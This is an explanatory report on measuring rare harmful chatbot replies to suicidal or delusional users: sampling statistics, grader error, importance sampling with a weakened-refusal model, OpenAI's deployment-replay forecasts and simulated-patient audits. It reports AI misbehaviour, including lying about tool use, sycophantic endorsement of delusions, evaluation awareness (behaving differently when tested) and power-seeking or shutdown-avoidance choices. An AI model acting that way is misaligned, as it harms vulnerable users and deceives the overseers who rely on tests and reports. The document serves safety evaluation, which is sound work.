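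Measuring a failure rate takes many more tests than seeing one failure. Kim, Gu and colleagues calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million takes about 10 million runs. About 300,000 runs would give a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. A developer deciding whether to hold back a model may not need the exact rate, because one transcript of a chatbot encouraging a suicidal user to end their life could be reason enough.

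The formula also assumes that the tests are a random sample of the conversations that matter. A million results from asking the same 1,000 questions a thousand times each reveal nothing about the questions left out. Kim and colleagues found that failures can cluster on a few inputs. They gave three fairly small models about 100,000 variations of each of several school maths problems. On a problem about coloured juggling balls, 82% of one model's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. A tester who left out that fraction would have thought the model far more reliable than it was.

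### What a clean result rules out

A tester who sees no failures in *n* tests can still work out how high the failure rate might be. The usual limit is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 in 1,000. The true rate may be much lower, but 1,000 tests are too few to establish that.

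In the 1990s, some surgeons were reporting series of keyhole operations without a single death. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) reminded them to use 3/*n* as the maximum risk of an event that has not occurred in *n* operations, whenever *n* is above 30. Drug companies use the same rule for side effects that did not appear in their trials. A review of drug safety methods, *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, traces the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975, so it was already available to chatbot developers.

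The review adds that the rule also applies to subgroups, such as patients of a particular age. On OpenAI's 2025 percentages, a random sample of a million weekly users would include about 1,500 with explicit signs of suicidal planning. If the tester saw no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 3 in a million for users in general, but 3 in 1,500, or 1 in 500, for the suicidal users. With 1.8 million such users a week, that result would be consistent with the chatbot failing up to 3,600 of them every week.

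### When the grader is wrong

The calculation so far assumes that the tester recognises every failure and never mistakes a good reply for a bad one. Nobody can read 30 million conversations, so developers use a model to grade them, and models make both kinds of mistake.

In the 30 million tests needed to find the one-in-10-million failure, a grader with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about 30,000 conversations, alongside an average of three real failures. Somebody would have to read all the flagged conversations to find those three. At five minutes each, that would take about 2,500 hours, somewhat more than a year's work for one person. A large company could afford this, but the reviewers might disagree about which conversations were failures. The psychiatrists and psychologists who reviewed replies for OpenAI often disagreed with each other, although they would probably agree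 more about the most dangerous replies.

It is tempting to estimate the false alarms and subtract them. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, give a formula for this in their account of how Pinterest measures how often its users see content that breaks its rules. Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure and applies the formula only when the grader's errors become large enough to matter. If the grader catches a share *r* of real violations and wrongly flags a share *f* of everything else, the share it flags is:

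flagged = *r* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

Rearranging gives the true rate, *p* = (flagged − *f*) / (*r* − *f*). This correction is very useful when the true rate and the false-alarm rate *f* are both 0.1%, because about half of the flags are then false. If the true rate is 1 in 10 million, the correction is useless, because the developer would have to know *f* to within about 1 in 10 million. Measuring a 0.1% false-alarm rate that precisely would take about 100 billion conversations already known to be harmless.

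Graders can also miss failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated graders for chatbots that handle transactions, reports that a grader caught about a fifth of the failure patterns. A grader that missed four failures in five would raise the number of tests needed from 30 million to 150 million. If nobody has measured what share of failures the grader misses, a clean result puts no upper limit on the failure rate. According to the study, when a grader flags nothing, only independent labels from people can show how often the system fails.

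### Testing conversations like those of at-risk users

The figure of 30 million assumes that the tester draws conversations at random from ordinary use. Suppose that one user in 1,000 is at risk, and that the failure occurs in 1 in 10,000 of their conversations and in nobody else's. If at-risk users talk to the chatbot as often as other people do, the overall rate is still 1 in 10 million. But a tester who uses only conversations like theirs needs about 30,000 tests.

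| | Random conversations | Conversations like those of at-risk users |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Tests for a 95% chance of seeing a failure | 30 million | 30,000 |
| Average number of real failures in those tests | 3 | 3 |
| False alarms, at a rate of 0.1% | 30,000 | 30 |

Enriching the sample makes the grader's false alarms manageable too. One person could read 33 flagged conversations in an afternoon.

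A developer of OpenAI's size could run this many tests. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations. Long conversations cost more to run, but even at 200 replies per test, the total would be 6 million replies. ChatGPT would produce more than that in an hour if each of its weekly users sent one message a week. The claim that these failures are too rare to appear in tests is therefore correct for random samples of ordinary use, but not for tests aimed at the people in danger.

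The claim is also weaker than it seems if it assumes that bad replies are as rare as deaths. Deaths linked to chatbots are extremely rare, but developers test for replies that might contribute to a death. Most people who receive such a reply will survive, so the replies must be more common than the deaths, perhaps much more common.

A test set of 1,000 conversations, about the size of the one OpenAI described in October 2025, would have only a 9.5% chance of revealing a failure that occurs in one of every 10,000 conversations. A developer can raise that chance without adding tests by choosing harder scenarios, as OpenAI says it does.

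If the sample overrepresents risky cases by a known amount, the tester can correct for this. Pinterest's system picks widely seen and risky-looking images more often than others, then weights each image in inverse proportion to its chance of being picked. In the chatbot example, the tester would multiply the failure rate among at-risk users by their share of all users. If the true share were twice the estimate, the overall rate would also be twice as high. A developer can still see that a model is failing suicidal people without knowing the overall rate.

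These limits apply only if the tests resemble the conversations of real at-risk users. The failure might be ten times rarer in the tests than in real use, perhaps because the invented patients state their troubles more plainly than real ones. In that case, 30,000 clean tests would put the upper limit on the failure rate for real users at 1 in 1,000, not 1 in 10,000. If the failure appears only after a hundred exchanges and every test stops at ten, running more tests will not reveal it.

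The tester also has to know which users to imitate, which is easier for suicide than for delusion. Eugene Torres, the accountant who came to doubt reality, had no history of mental illness, so a sample of simulated psychiatric patients might have included nobody like him. A developer could still have tested long conversations about simulated universes, but only if it had thought of that topic.

Even if 30,000 well-matched tests produce no failures, the failure rate among at-risk users could still be as high as 1 in 10,000. On the assumptions above, that rate would mean about 120 failures a week among 1.2 billion users. To lower this upper limit to one failure a week, the developer would need about 3.6 million tests with no failures.

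### Forecasting failures that the tests did not show

A test that records only whether the model failed discards information about how likely it was to fail. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a good reply on one try and a terrible one on the next. One prompt might produce a harmful reply once in 10,000 tries and another once in a billion, but a tester who tries each prompt once will almost certainly record two passes.

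*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses this hidden difference to predict failures in a much larger set of prompts. The method starts with the elicitation probability, the chance that one given prompt produces a specified behaviour when the model answers it once. A tester can estimate it by asking the same prompt many times. If the behaviour is a fixed sentence, the tester can calculate the chance with less computation by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word. This works even when the chance is far too small to observe directly.

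Most prompts have very low elicitation probabilities, and much of the danger comes from the few highest. The more prompts people send, the higher the highest is likely to be. To predict how fast it rises, Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* into a score:

ψ = −log(−log *p*)

The score rises with the probability. Taking logarithms twice spreads out the tiny probabilities so that the highest scores follow a simple pattern. Extreme value theory, the statistics of very large and very small values, shows that the maximum of a large sample tends towards one of three types of distribution under fairly general conditions. The researchers assume that it is the Gumbel distribution here. In its upper tail, the share *S* of prompts that score above ψ shrinks exponentially as ψ rises, so its logarithm falls along a straight line:

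log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

Here *a* is negative. The researchers estimate *a* and *b* by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test set. They then extend it to scores that only one prompt in 10,000 or one in 100,000 would reach. Let *Q* be the score that one prompt in *n* exceeds. At that score *S* is 1/*n*, and log(1/*n*) is −log *n*, so:

−log *n* = *aQ* + *b*

*Q* = −(log *n* + *b*) / *a*

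The paper's last formula has the sign of *b* reversed. Undoing the two logarithms turns the score *Q* back into a probability: *p* = exp(−exp(−*Q*)).

Suppose, as an invented example, that the highest elicitation probability is 1 in a million among 100 prompts and 1 in 10,000 among 1,000 prompts. Then −ln *p* has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If the tail is a straight line, −ln *p* falls by another third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. For simplicity, the line here is drawn through only two points, which gives *a* ≈ −5.68 and *b* ≈ −19.52.

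| Number of prompts | Highest elicitation probability | −ln *p* | Score ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in a million | 13.8 | −2.63 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 | −2.22 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% | 6.1 | −1.81 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% | 4.1 | −1.41 |

A tester who tried each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly have seen no failure. The forecast is that 100,000 prompts will probably include one that fails about once in every 60 tries.

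The forecast is also sensitive to single measurements, since a fivefold difference in one of them changes the result roughly thirteenfold. In this example, if the highest probability among the 1,000 prompts had been 1 in 50,000, the forecast for 100,000 would have been about 0.13%. Fitting the line to ten points reduces this sensitivity, but ten is still a small number.

A high-risk prompt is not the only danger. If the prompts have elicitation probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the chance of at least one failure when each is asked once is:

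1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

This is the earlier detection formula, except that each prompt has its own failure rate. If ten million prompts are each sent once, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, about ten will fail, even though no single prompt looks dangerous.

### How accurate the forecasts were

To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts on each of 19 topics involving dangerous chemicals or biological agents. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 prompts were used to forecast for 90,000. The average error across all settings was about 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so some of the misses must have been very large.

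A forecast that is too low is worse for safety than one that is too high, because it could lead a developer to release a dangerous model. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and not just the highest, did so 72% of the time, and its underestimates tended to be larger.

In most of these tests the researchers calculated the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or keyword. This takes little computation, but one sentence can't represent the thousands of ways a chatbot can endorse a delusion. In a smaller experiment the researchers drew between 100 and 500 replies to each prompt and checked whether each reply contained a telltale word anywhere. The forecasts remained accurate, and were right 75% of the time about whether the worst prompt would fail in more than half of its tries.

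In another experiment, closer to ordinary use, the researchers varied the instructions that set up a model as, say, a medical or sales assistant, and forecast how likely it was to choose answers that involved seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. The questions were multiple-choice, and a model may behave differently in an open conversation.

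The method assumes that the test prompts and the real prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues suggest building the test set from past use or a small trial release, but they did not study what happens when the two differ. People in crisis may use a new model differently from the old one, especially if it is warmer or remembers more about them. The forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many prompts as the test set. Forecasting from 1,000 prompts to a billion would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million, and nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far.

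The paper appeared in February 2025, after the first release of GPT-4o, so OpenAI could not have relied on it when deciding to release the model. OpenAI could have used the rule of three and an enriched sample.

### Making rare replies common enough to count

Estimating an elicitation probability by asking repeatedly is slow, but it can reveal harmful replies that a single test would miss. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to several small models. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 replies to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

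They then used importance sampling to get similar estimates from far fewer replies. This method resembles enrichment, but the tester makes the model more dangerous instead of choosing riskier users, and then corrects the estimate for that change.

To make the unsafe version, the researchers compare the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while processing text, on harmful and harmless requests. The average difference gives a direction associated with refusing. Partly removing this direction makes the model refuse less often. The researchers then draw replies from the unsafe version and have a grader label them. Each harmful reply *x* counts in proportion to how much less likely the original model was to give it:

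weight = (probability of *x* in the original) / (probability of *x* in the unsafe version)

The sum of the weights of the harmful replies, divided by the total number of replies, estimates how often the original model would respond harmfully.

Suppose, for simplicity, that a prompt has only one possible harmful reply, which the original model gives once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version gives half the time. Among 500 replies from the unsafe version, about 250 will be harmful, each with a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. Their weights add up to about 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives about 0.0001, which is the original model's rate of harmful replies. Five hundred replies from the original model would have only about a 5% chance of including the harmful one.

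The unsafe version must not differ too much from the original. If it mostly gives replies that the original almost never would, nearly all the weights are tiny and a few large ones determine the estimate. Angell and colleagues reduce this problem by blending the two models, or by letting the unsafe version write only the opening words, and they search for the settings that make the estimates vary least. They needed only a tenth to a twentieth as many replies to match the estimates from ordinary repeated sampling, and about 500 replies were enough to estimate a probability near 1 in 10,000.

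The method also worked for sycophancy, which is more relevant to delusional spirals than dangerous instructions are. The researchers asked two models 20 harmless but leading questions, such as whether the model agreed with an opinion the user had just given. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greatest when sycophantic replies were rare.

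The researchers also had a model reword 309 of the harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more persuasive. The chance of a harmful reply often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% with the most dangerous rewording. A developer that tests one way of expressing suicidal thoughts may therefore learn little about how the model responds to others. An enriched sample needs varied wording as well as the right kind of user.

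Importance sampling of this kind requires access to the model's internal workings, so OpenAI could apply it to ChatGPT but outside researchers could not. The grader's errors also affect the estimate, and Angell and colleagues tried the method only on single questions and replies. For longer conversations, they sketch an extension in which a simulated user writes the next message and the weights for each reply are multiplied together. The method is hardest to use on long conversations, which matter most here, because the combined weights could become extremely small. If the original model were 10% less likely than the unsafe version to give each reply, a conversation with 200 replies would have a weight of about 1 in 1.4 billion.

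Other methods need no access to the model's internals. Working on maths problems, Kim and colleagues gradually shifted their sampling towards the inputs that caused the most failures, then corrected for the shift. In the best case this required 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling, but the reduction was usually much smaller, and it shrank when failures were spread widely.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that estimates the probability of a rare behaviour in stages, with as few as 200 tests. If one reply in ten passes a mild threshold, one in ten of those passes a stricter one, and so on, six stages reach a behaviour that occurs once in a million replies, without the tester having to collect a million. At each stage, the program looks for new prompts near those whose replies passed. The researchers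 point out that red-teaming can find severe failures but does not show how probable they are. They used their method on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

They measured extremely long replies and, in the open models only, endless repetition. They warn against reading the results as rates in real use because their prompts were artificial strings of words. A computer can also score the length of a reply exactly, but applying the method to delusion would require a grader that could reliably rank replies from mildly flattering to dangerous.

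## Replaying real conversations through an unreleased model

A developer whose chatbot is already in use can test a new model on its customers' conversations instead of inventing prompts. Deployment Simulation, a method OpenAI published in June 2026, does this to forecast how often an unreleased model will misbehave.

### How the method works

The method has five steps:

1. The researchers draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including the sampled message and delete the rest.
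2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed.
4. A grader labels each reply for every known kind. The share it flags is the forecast for the new model.
5. After release, the researchers run the same grader on the new model's real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

Suppose a user has spent 40 messages developing a theory of time with the old model, and the 41st is selected for the sample. The new model receives the whole conversation up to that point and replies to that message. A list of single questions would never put it in that position. Because the sample is random, the share of flagged replies directly estimates their rate in ordinary use, whereas an enriched sample would need a correction to give that estimate.

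### The test on four releases

Williams and colleagues analysed 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations cover GPT-5 and three successors, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, in the "Thinking" versions, which write out their reasoning before they reply. The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, from hate speech to lying about using a tool.

The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. For GPT-5.4, they registered predictions on March 6, 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered revised predictions on April 20, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The published forecasts were therefore made without knowledge of the results, but OpenAI did not have the revised figures when it released the model.

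The typical forecast was fairly close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. When a rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%). OpenAI's existing tests, which used difficult prompts that had drawn bad replies from earlier models, predicted it correctly in 7 of the 13 (54%).

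There are only thirteen cases, and only four come from GPT-5.4. Three of the six misses from the difficult prompts were on extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the tests could not predict any change.

A tougher test is whether the simulation predicts better than simply assuming that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories but no better on average. It did well where rates changed most, and was closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. For example, lying about tools roughly tripled, from 65 to 207 per 100,000 replies, and the forecast was 198.

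The simulation's worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Predicting no change from the old rate of 11 would have been much more accurate.

Calculator hacking is also the only evidence that the audit can find something new. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that their audit would have caught it before release. However, they ran this check after they knew about the behaviour, which was relatively common.

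### Two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation does not behave like the real product, or because people send the new model different messages. To separate the two, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. If *F* is the forecast, *A* the actual rate and *S* the rate in this extra replay, then:

*F*/*A* = (*F*/*S*) × (*S*/*A*)

*S* and *A* come from the same model and the same conversations, so *S*/*A* measures how faithful the simulation is. *F* and *S* come from the same model and the same simulation, so *F*/*S* measures the effect of using old conversations. The two errors can cancel, so a forecast can be perfect by luck if the simulation doubles the rate and the old conversations halve it.

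Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. With a perfectly faithful simulation, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and they have since fixed that software. Web searches and other tools are harder to reproduce because their results change from day to day.

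### Can the model tell that it is a test?

If a model detects that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, it may behave better than it would with the public. For example, it might reply to a suicidal user more carefully than usual if it detected signs that the user was invented, and the developer would then underestimate the danger.

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed whole conversations to separate copies of the model and asked whether each conversation was a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested and, as a third measure, for any thought about how someone would grade or oversee it. The table compares real use and replayed conversations with tests designed to catch models scheming or cheating.

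| Sign of evaluation awareness | Real use | Replayed conversations | Scheming and cheating tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model labels the conversation a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | Almost 100% |
| Reasoning mentions being tested | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% |
| Reasoning concerns grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 62% to 76% |

Replayed conversations seem ordinary to the model because they are real up to the last reply. But none of the conventional tests in the comparison involved a person in distress. They were mostly coding and maths problems, which the model often recognised as tests by their format, such as an exam-style question. The study therefore does not show how easily a model would recognise a test conversation with an invented patient.

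The advantage may also shrink with newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, describes a replay of 54,218 coding tasks from the company's employees. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor and 0.76% in the original work. Another model simulated the tools in those replays, which may have given Astra clues that an ordinary chat would not.

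### Forecasts for self-harm, delusion and emotional reliance

Three of the 20 categories directly concern at-risk users. "Self-harm" means unsafe assistance with self-harm or suicide. "Mental health" means mirroring, reinforcing or escalating delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs. "Emotional reliance" means encouraging harmful dependency or exclusivity, or manipulating the user. An appendix to the paper gives their rates per 100,000 replies:

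| Category | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Mental health | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |

In all three categories, the old rate predicted the new one better than the simulation did. Replies that encouraged emotional reliance became about two and a half times as common, although the simulation had forecast a slight decrease. The 92% success rate does not cover these categories, because OpenAI had no comparable difficult-prompt scores for mental health or emotional reliance, and the self-harm rate never changed enough to be included in the 13 cases.

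These forecasts are based on few flagged replies. The GPT-5.4 forecast used a sample of about 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations, so a rate of 5.5 in 100,000 represents roughly ten flagged replies, and the mental health forecast represents about six. If the grader wrongly flagged 3 replies in 100,000, most of GPT-5.4's actual self-harm rate would be false alarms.

Still, these forecasts are hard to reconcile with the premise that such failures are too rare to appear in tests, because the failures appeared in a random sample. Before looking at any of GPT-5.4's real conversations, the researchers predicted that it would give unsafe help with self-harm in about five of every 100,000 replies. The graded rate was about 3.7, which would mean 37,000 such failures in a billion replies. Most would probably not contribute to a death, because the category covers all unsafe help, including less severe cases.

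The categories also omit ordinary sycophancy, such as praising a reckless business plan, although the same tendency can feed a delusion. The audit for new problems looked only for misaligned behaviour such as deception, so it might have missed a new kind of psychological harm. The forecast for helping with violent crime was exactly right, at 15.9 in 100,000, but the replies in the Soelberg case, which allegedly confirmed a man's fear of a conspiracy, would fall under mental health.

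### What the replay leaves out

The method's floor of about 1 in 200,000 messages is for all users combined. About 300 of every 200,000 messages would come from users with explicit signs of suicidal planning, based on OpenAI's 2025 percentages and assuming these users write as often as everyone else. If a model gave a dangerous reply to one in 300 of their messages and to no one else's, its overall failure rate would be right at the floor.

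Williams and colleagues suggest looking for rarer failures by including more conversations in which they are more likely to occur. OpenAI already has software that checks conversations for signs of psychosis and suicidal planning, so it could select the flagged ones and replay thousands of them. DelusionEval, a separate test, also reuses real conversations.

The new model writes only one reply in each replayed conversation, and a bigger sample would not change that. The earlier replies come from the old model, which may have kept the conversation sensible. Suppose a new model endorses a user's false belief in 2% of its replies, but in 50% after it has endorsed the belief once. If the old model never endorsed it, the replay would show a rate of 2%. In real conversations with 50 replies from the new model, nearly 20% of those replies would endorse the belief.

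In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the researchers' forecasts. The researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations, which contain its own earlier replies. In every category, the resulting rate was within a factor of about 2.5 of the rate from replaying GPT-5.2's conversations, which is somewhat reassuring. The gap might be larger for two models that differ more in warmth or agreeableness.

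Users may also behave differently with a new model, which a replay does not capture. Someone who would have stayed up all night with a more engaging model still stops where the old conversation stopped. Williams and colleagues caution that their results do not show that the forecasts would stay accurate if a model's capabilities changed suddenly. The check after release should reveal such a change, but by then people will already have used the model.

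The sample also excludes users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and all Temporary Chats, a more private mode. A person writing about suicide has an obvious reason to opt out or use a Temporary Chat, so the sample may contain too few of the conversations that matter most here. The researchers also left out conversations with attached files and traffic from apps that other companies build on OpenAI's models.

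The restriction to Thinking models may matter even more. In *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for an August update, OpenAI tested its models at their lowest reasoning settings because these account for "the vast majority of usage". The published accuracy figures therefore come from a kind of model that most people were probably not using.

A developer also needs past conversations to replay. A company launching its first chatbot has none, and OpenAI had none from ChatGPT before November 2022.

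### Public conversations and outside auditors

People outside OpenAI cannot see its users' conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million chats from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older ChatGPT models in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these chats through each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's private data. The forecasts were right about which of two models behaved better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

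*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. About 95% of the forecasts fell within a factor of 11 of the real rate. Outsiders usually cannot read a model's private reasoning, but hiding this reasoning from the grader only raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.

Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 of the chats through 15 models from four companies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates test conversations, and the two methods ranked those models almost identically. An OpenAI model did the grading and may have favoured its own family. Sheahan and Carroll also suspect that both methods may mostly measure common, minor faults, in which case a good ranking would be weak evidence about rare, severe ones.

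An outside auditor could therefore use WildChat to notice that one model generally behaves worse than another, but the dataset is poorly suited to finding delusional spirals. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% are only a greeting. People who knew strangers would read their chats may also have left out their worst troubles. Even if they had not, 100,000 replies would include only about four unsafe ones on self-harm at GPT-5.4's actual rate.

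OpenAI could help by replaying its long conversations with distressed users and publishing the rates it finds, without releasing anyone's messages. So far, the evidence that the method works comes from OpenAI's own researchers.

### How OpenAI has used the forecasts

OpenAI was already using an early version of this method in April, when its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) called it experimental and acknowledged "sometimes significant biases" in the method's estimates. By July, the company had more confidence in it. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations through one of the new models, GPT-5.6 Sol, and forecast that unacceptable mental health replies would fall by about 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02%.

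OpenAI treated a change as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, and it did not adjust for testing many categories at once. The mental health result could therefore be due to chance. Multi-turn tests with simulated users, reported in the same document, make that less likely. On mental health, the share of acceptable replies rose from 82% with GPT-5.5 to 99% with GPT-5.6 Sol. On self-harm, it changed little, from 87% to 86%, and the replay had found no significant change there either.

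According to the July report, OpenAI had changed its simulation so much since April that it could not fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts against what happened. The new mental health rates are several times GPT-5.4's 5 in 100,000, but because the measurement also changed, an outsider cannot tell whether the models had become worse. Forecasts can help hold a company to account only if the company keeps its measurements stable long enough to check them.

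OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default models in August, and its report on the update contains no forecast of this kind. In its multi-turn test on self-harm, acceptable replies fell from 97% with the previous model to 90% with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies when it tried the new model on real traffic, and it said it would investigate the difference. Both results could be right, because the simulated users were deliberately difficult and a trial on ordinary traffic would include few people in crisis.

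## Tests with simulated and real at-risk users

Replaying ordinary conversations shows how a new model treats users in general, few of whom are in crisis. Other tests focus on the users most at risk. In some, a language model plays a person with depression or psychosis and talks to the chatbot for many turns. Another test uses transcripts from people who say they were harmed.

### Why single questions miss the danger

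OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives the example of someone who has not slept for two nights and enthusiastically tells ChatGPT that they are invincible and can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might take this as play and subtly reinforce the idea by exploring it with curiosity. A grader who saw only one such reply, perhaps a friendly question about where the user would like to go, might find nothing wrong with it. But after ten such replies, ChatGPT would have helped a possibly manic person plan a long and dangerous drive.

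In the same statement, from August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that goes against its safeguards. OpenAI did not say why this happens. One likely reason is that a language model continues the text it is given. After hundreds of warm and agreeable replies, another one is the most natural continuation, and the safety training has to outweigh all of them.

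In Anthropic's figures from December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to about 99% of single messages that showed a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, but in only 86% of scenarios with several turns. When it had to continue real conversations that older Claude models had begun, the figure was 70%. The last two tests also contained harder situations, so conversation length alone may not explain the whole drop.

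Most public tests of health chatbots consist of single questions. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2026) examined 18,707 consumer queries from six benchmarks, the test sets that researchers use to compare models. About 92% were single questions. Only 73 queries (0.39%) involved suicidal thoughts and 36 (0.19%) involved self-harm, and most of these came from posts on medical forums. The newest group of benchmarks, which includes simulated conversations with a chatbot, had nine queries about suicidal thoughts and five about self-harm. If a model handled all nine well, its failure rate in such conversations could still be as high as 28%, because a model with that failure rate would handle all nine well about 5% of the time (0.72⁹ ≈ 0.05).

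These shares are about the same as in ordinary use, where OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning, but a useful test needs a higher share of such cases. Rajkomar and colleagues claim only that the benchmarks provide no evidence of whether models do worse in the missing situations. Their audit covered general health benchmarks, not the specialised mental health tests that several research groups were building at the time.

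### Simulated psychiatric patients

Chatbot replies that would help most people can harm some vulnerable users. Reassurance calms an ordinary worry, but someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) may seek it repeatedly, and each reassurance can strengthen the compulsion. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes this pattern as a vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop and presents SIM-VAIL, an automated test for it.

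Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays the user. Each simulated user has one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, OCD or insecure attachment) and one of six aims, such as having a belief confirmed, getting help with a risky plan or coming to depend on the chatbot. The simulated user stays in character while trying to steer the chatbot into a failure, but must not ask outright for instructions for self-harm, violence or crime. The conversation ends after ten turns, or sooner if Sonnet, as the user, judges that the chatbot has failed. Claude Opus 4.5 then scores the whole conversation from 1 to 10 on 13 kinds of risk, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores each exchange separately.

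The researchers ran each of the 30 profiles three times against nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations. In at least 518 of them (64%), the chatbot gave a reply that scored 7 or higher for concerning behaviour. Replies were worst for simulated users with psychosis or mania and least bad for those with OCD. Scores were significantly lower when the researchers simulated healthy adults with the same six aims, so the users' vulnerability contributed to the high scores, not just the adversarial questioning.

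Scores also rose as conversations went on, fastest with mania and psychosis. Some conversations deteriorated gradually, some went wrong soon after the first turn, and others recovered. A test of only the opening exchange would have missed most of these changes.

To find out whether one bad reply leads to others, the researchers took the first reply in a conversation to score at least 7 on the ten-point scale, replaced it with a calmer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's later replies were slightly less concerning than those in an unaltered copy of the conversation, by about 0.4 points, and the difference lasted for all five turns they measured. Softening the user's preceding message also lowered the score of the chatbot's reply, which suggests that the chatbots were largely following the user's lead.

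Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with an average of 1.02, close to the lowest possible score. GPT-5 came next with 3.02, and Grok 4 did worst. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except in the Grok family. Claude had also played the user and graded the results, so the researchers retested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles. Its average rose to 1.9, still lower than GPT-5's original score.

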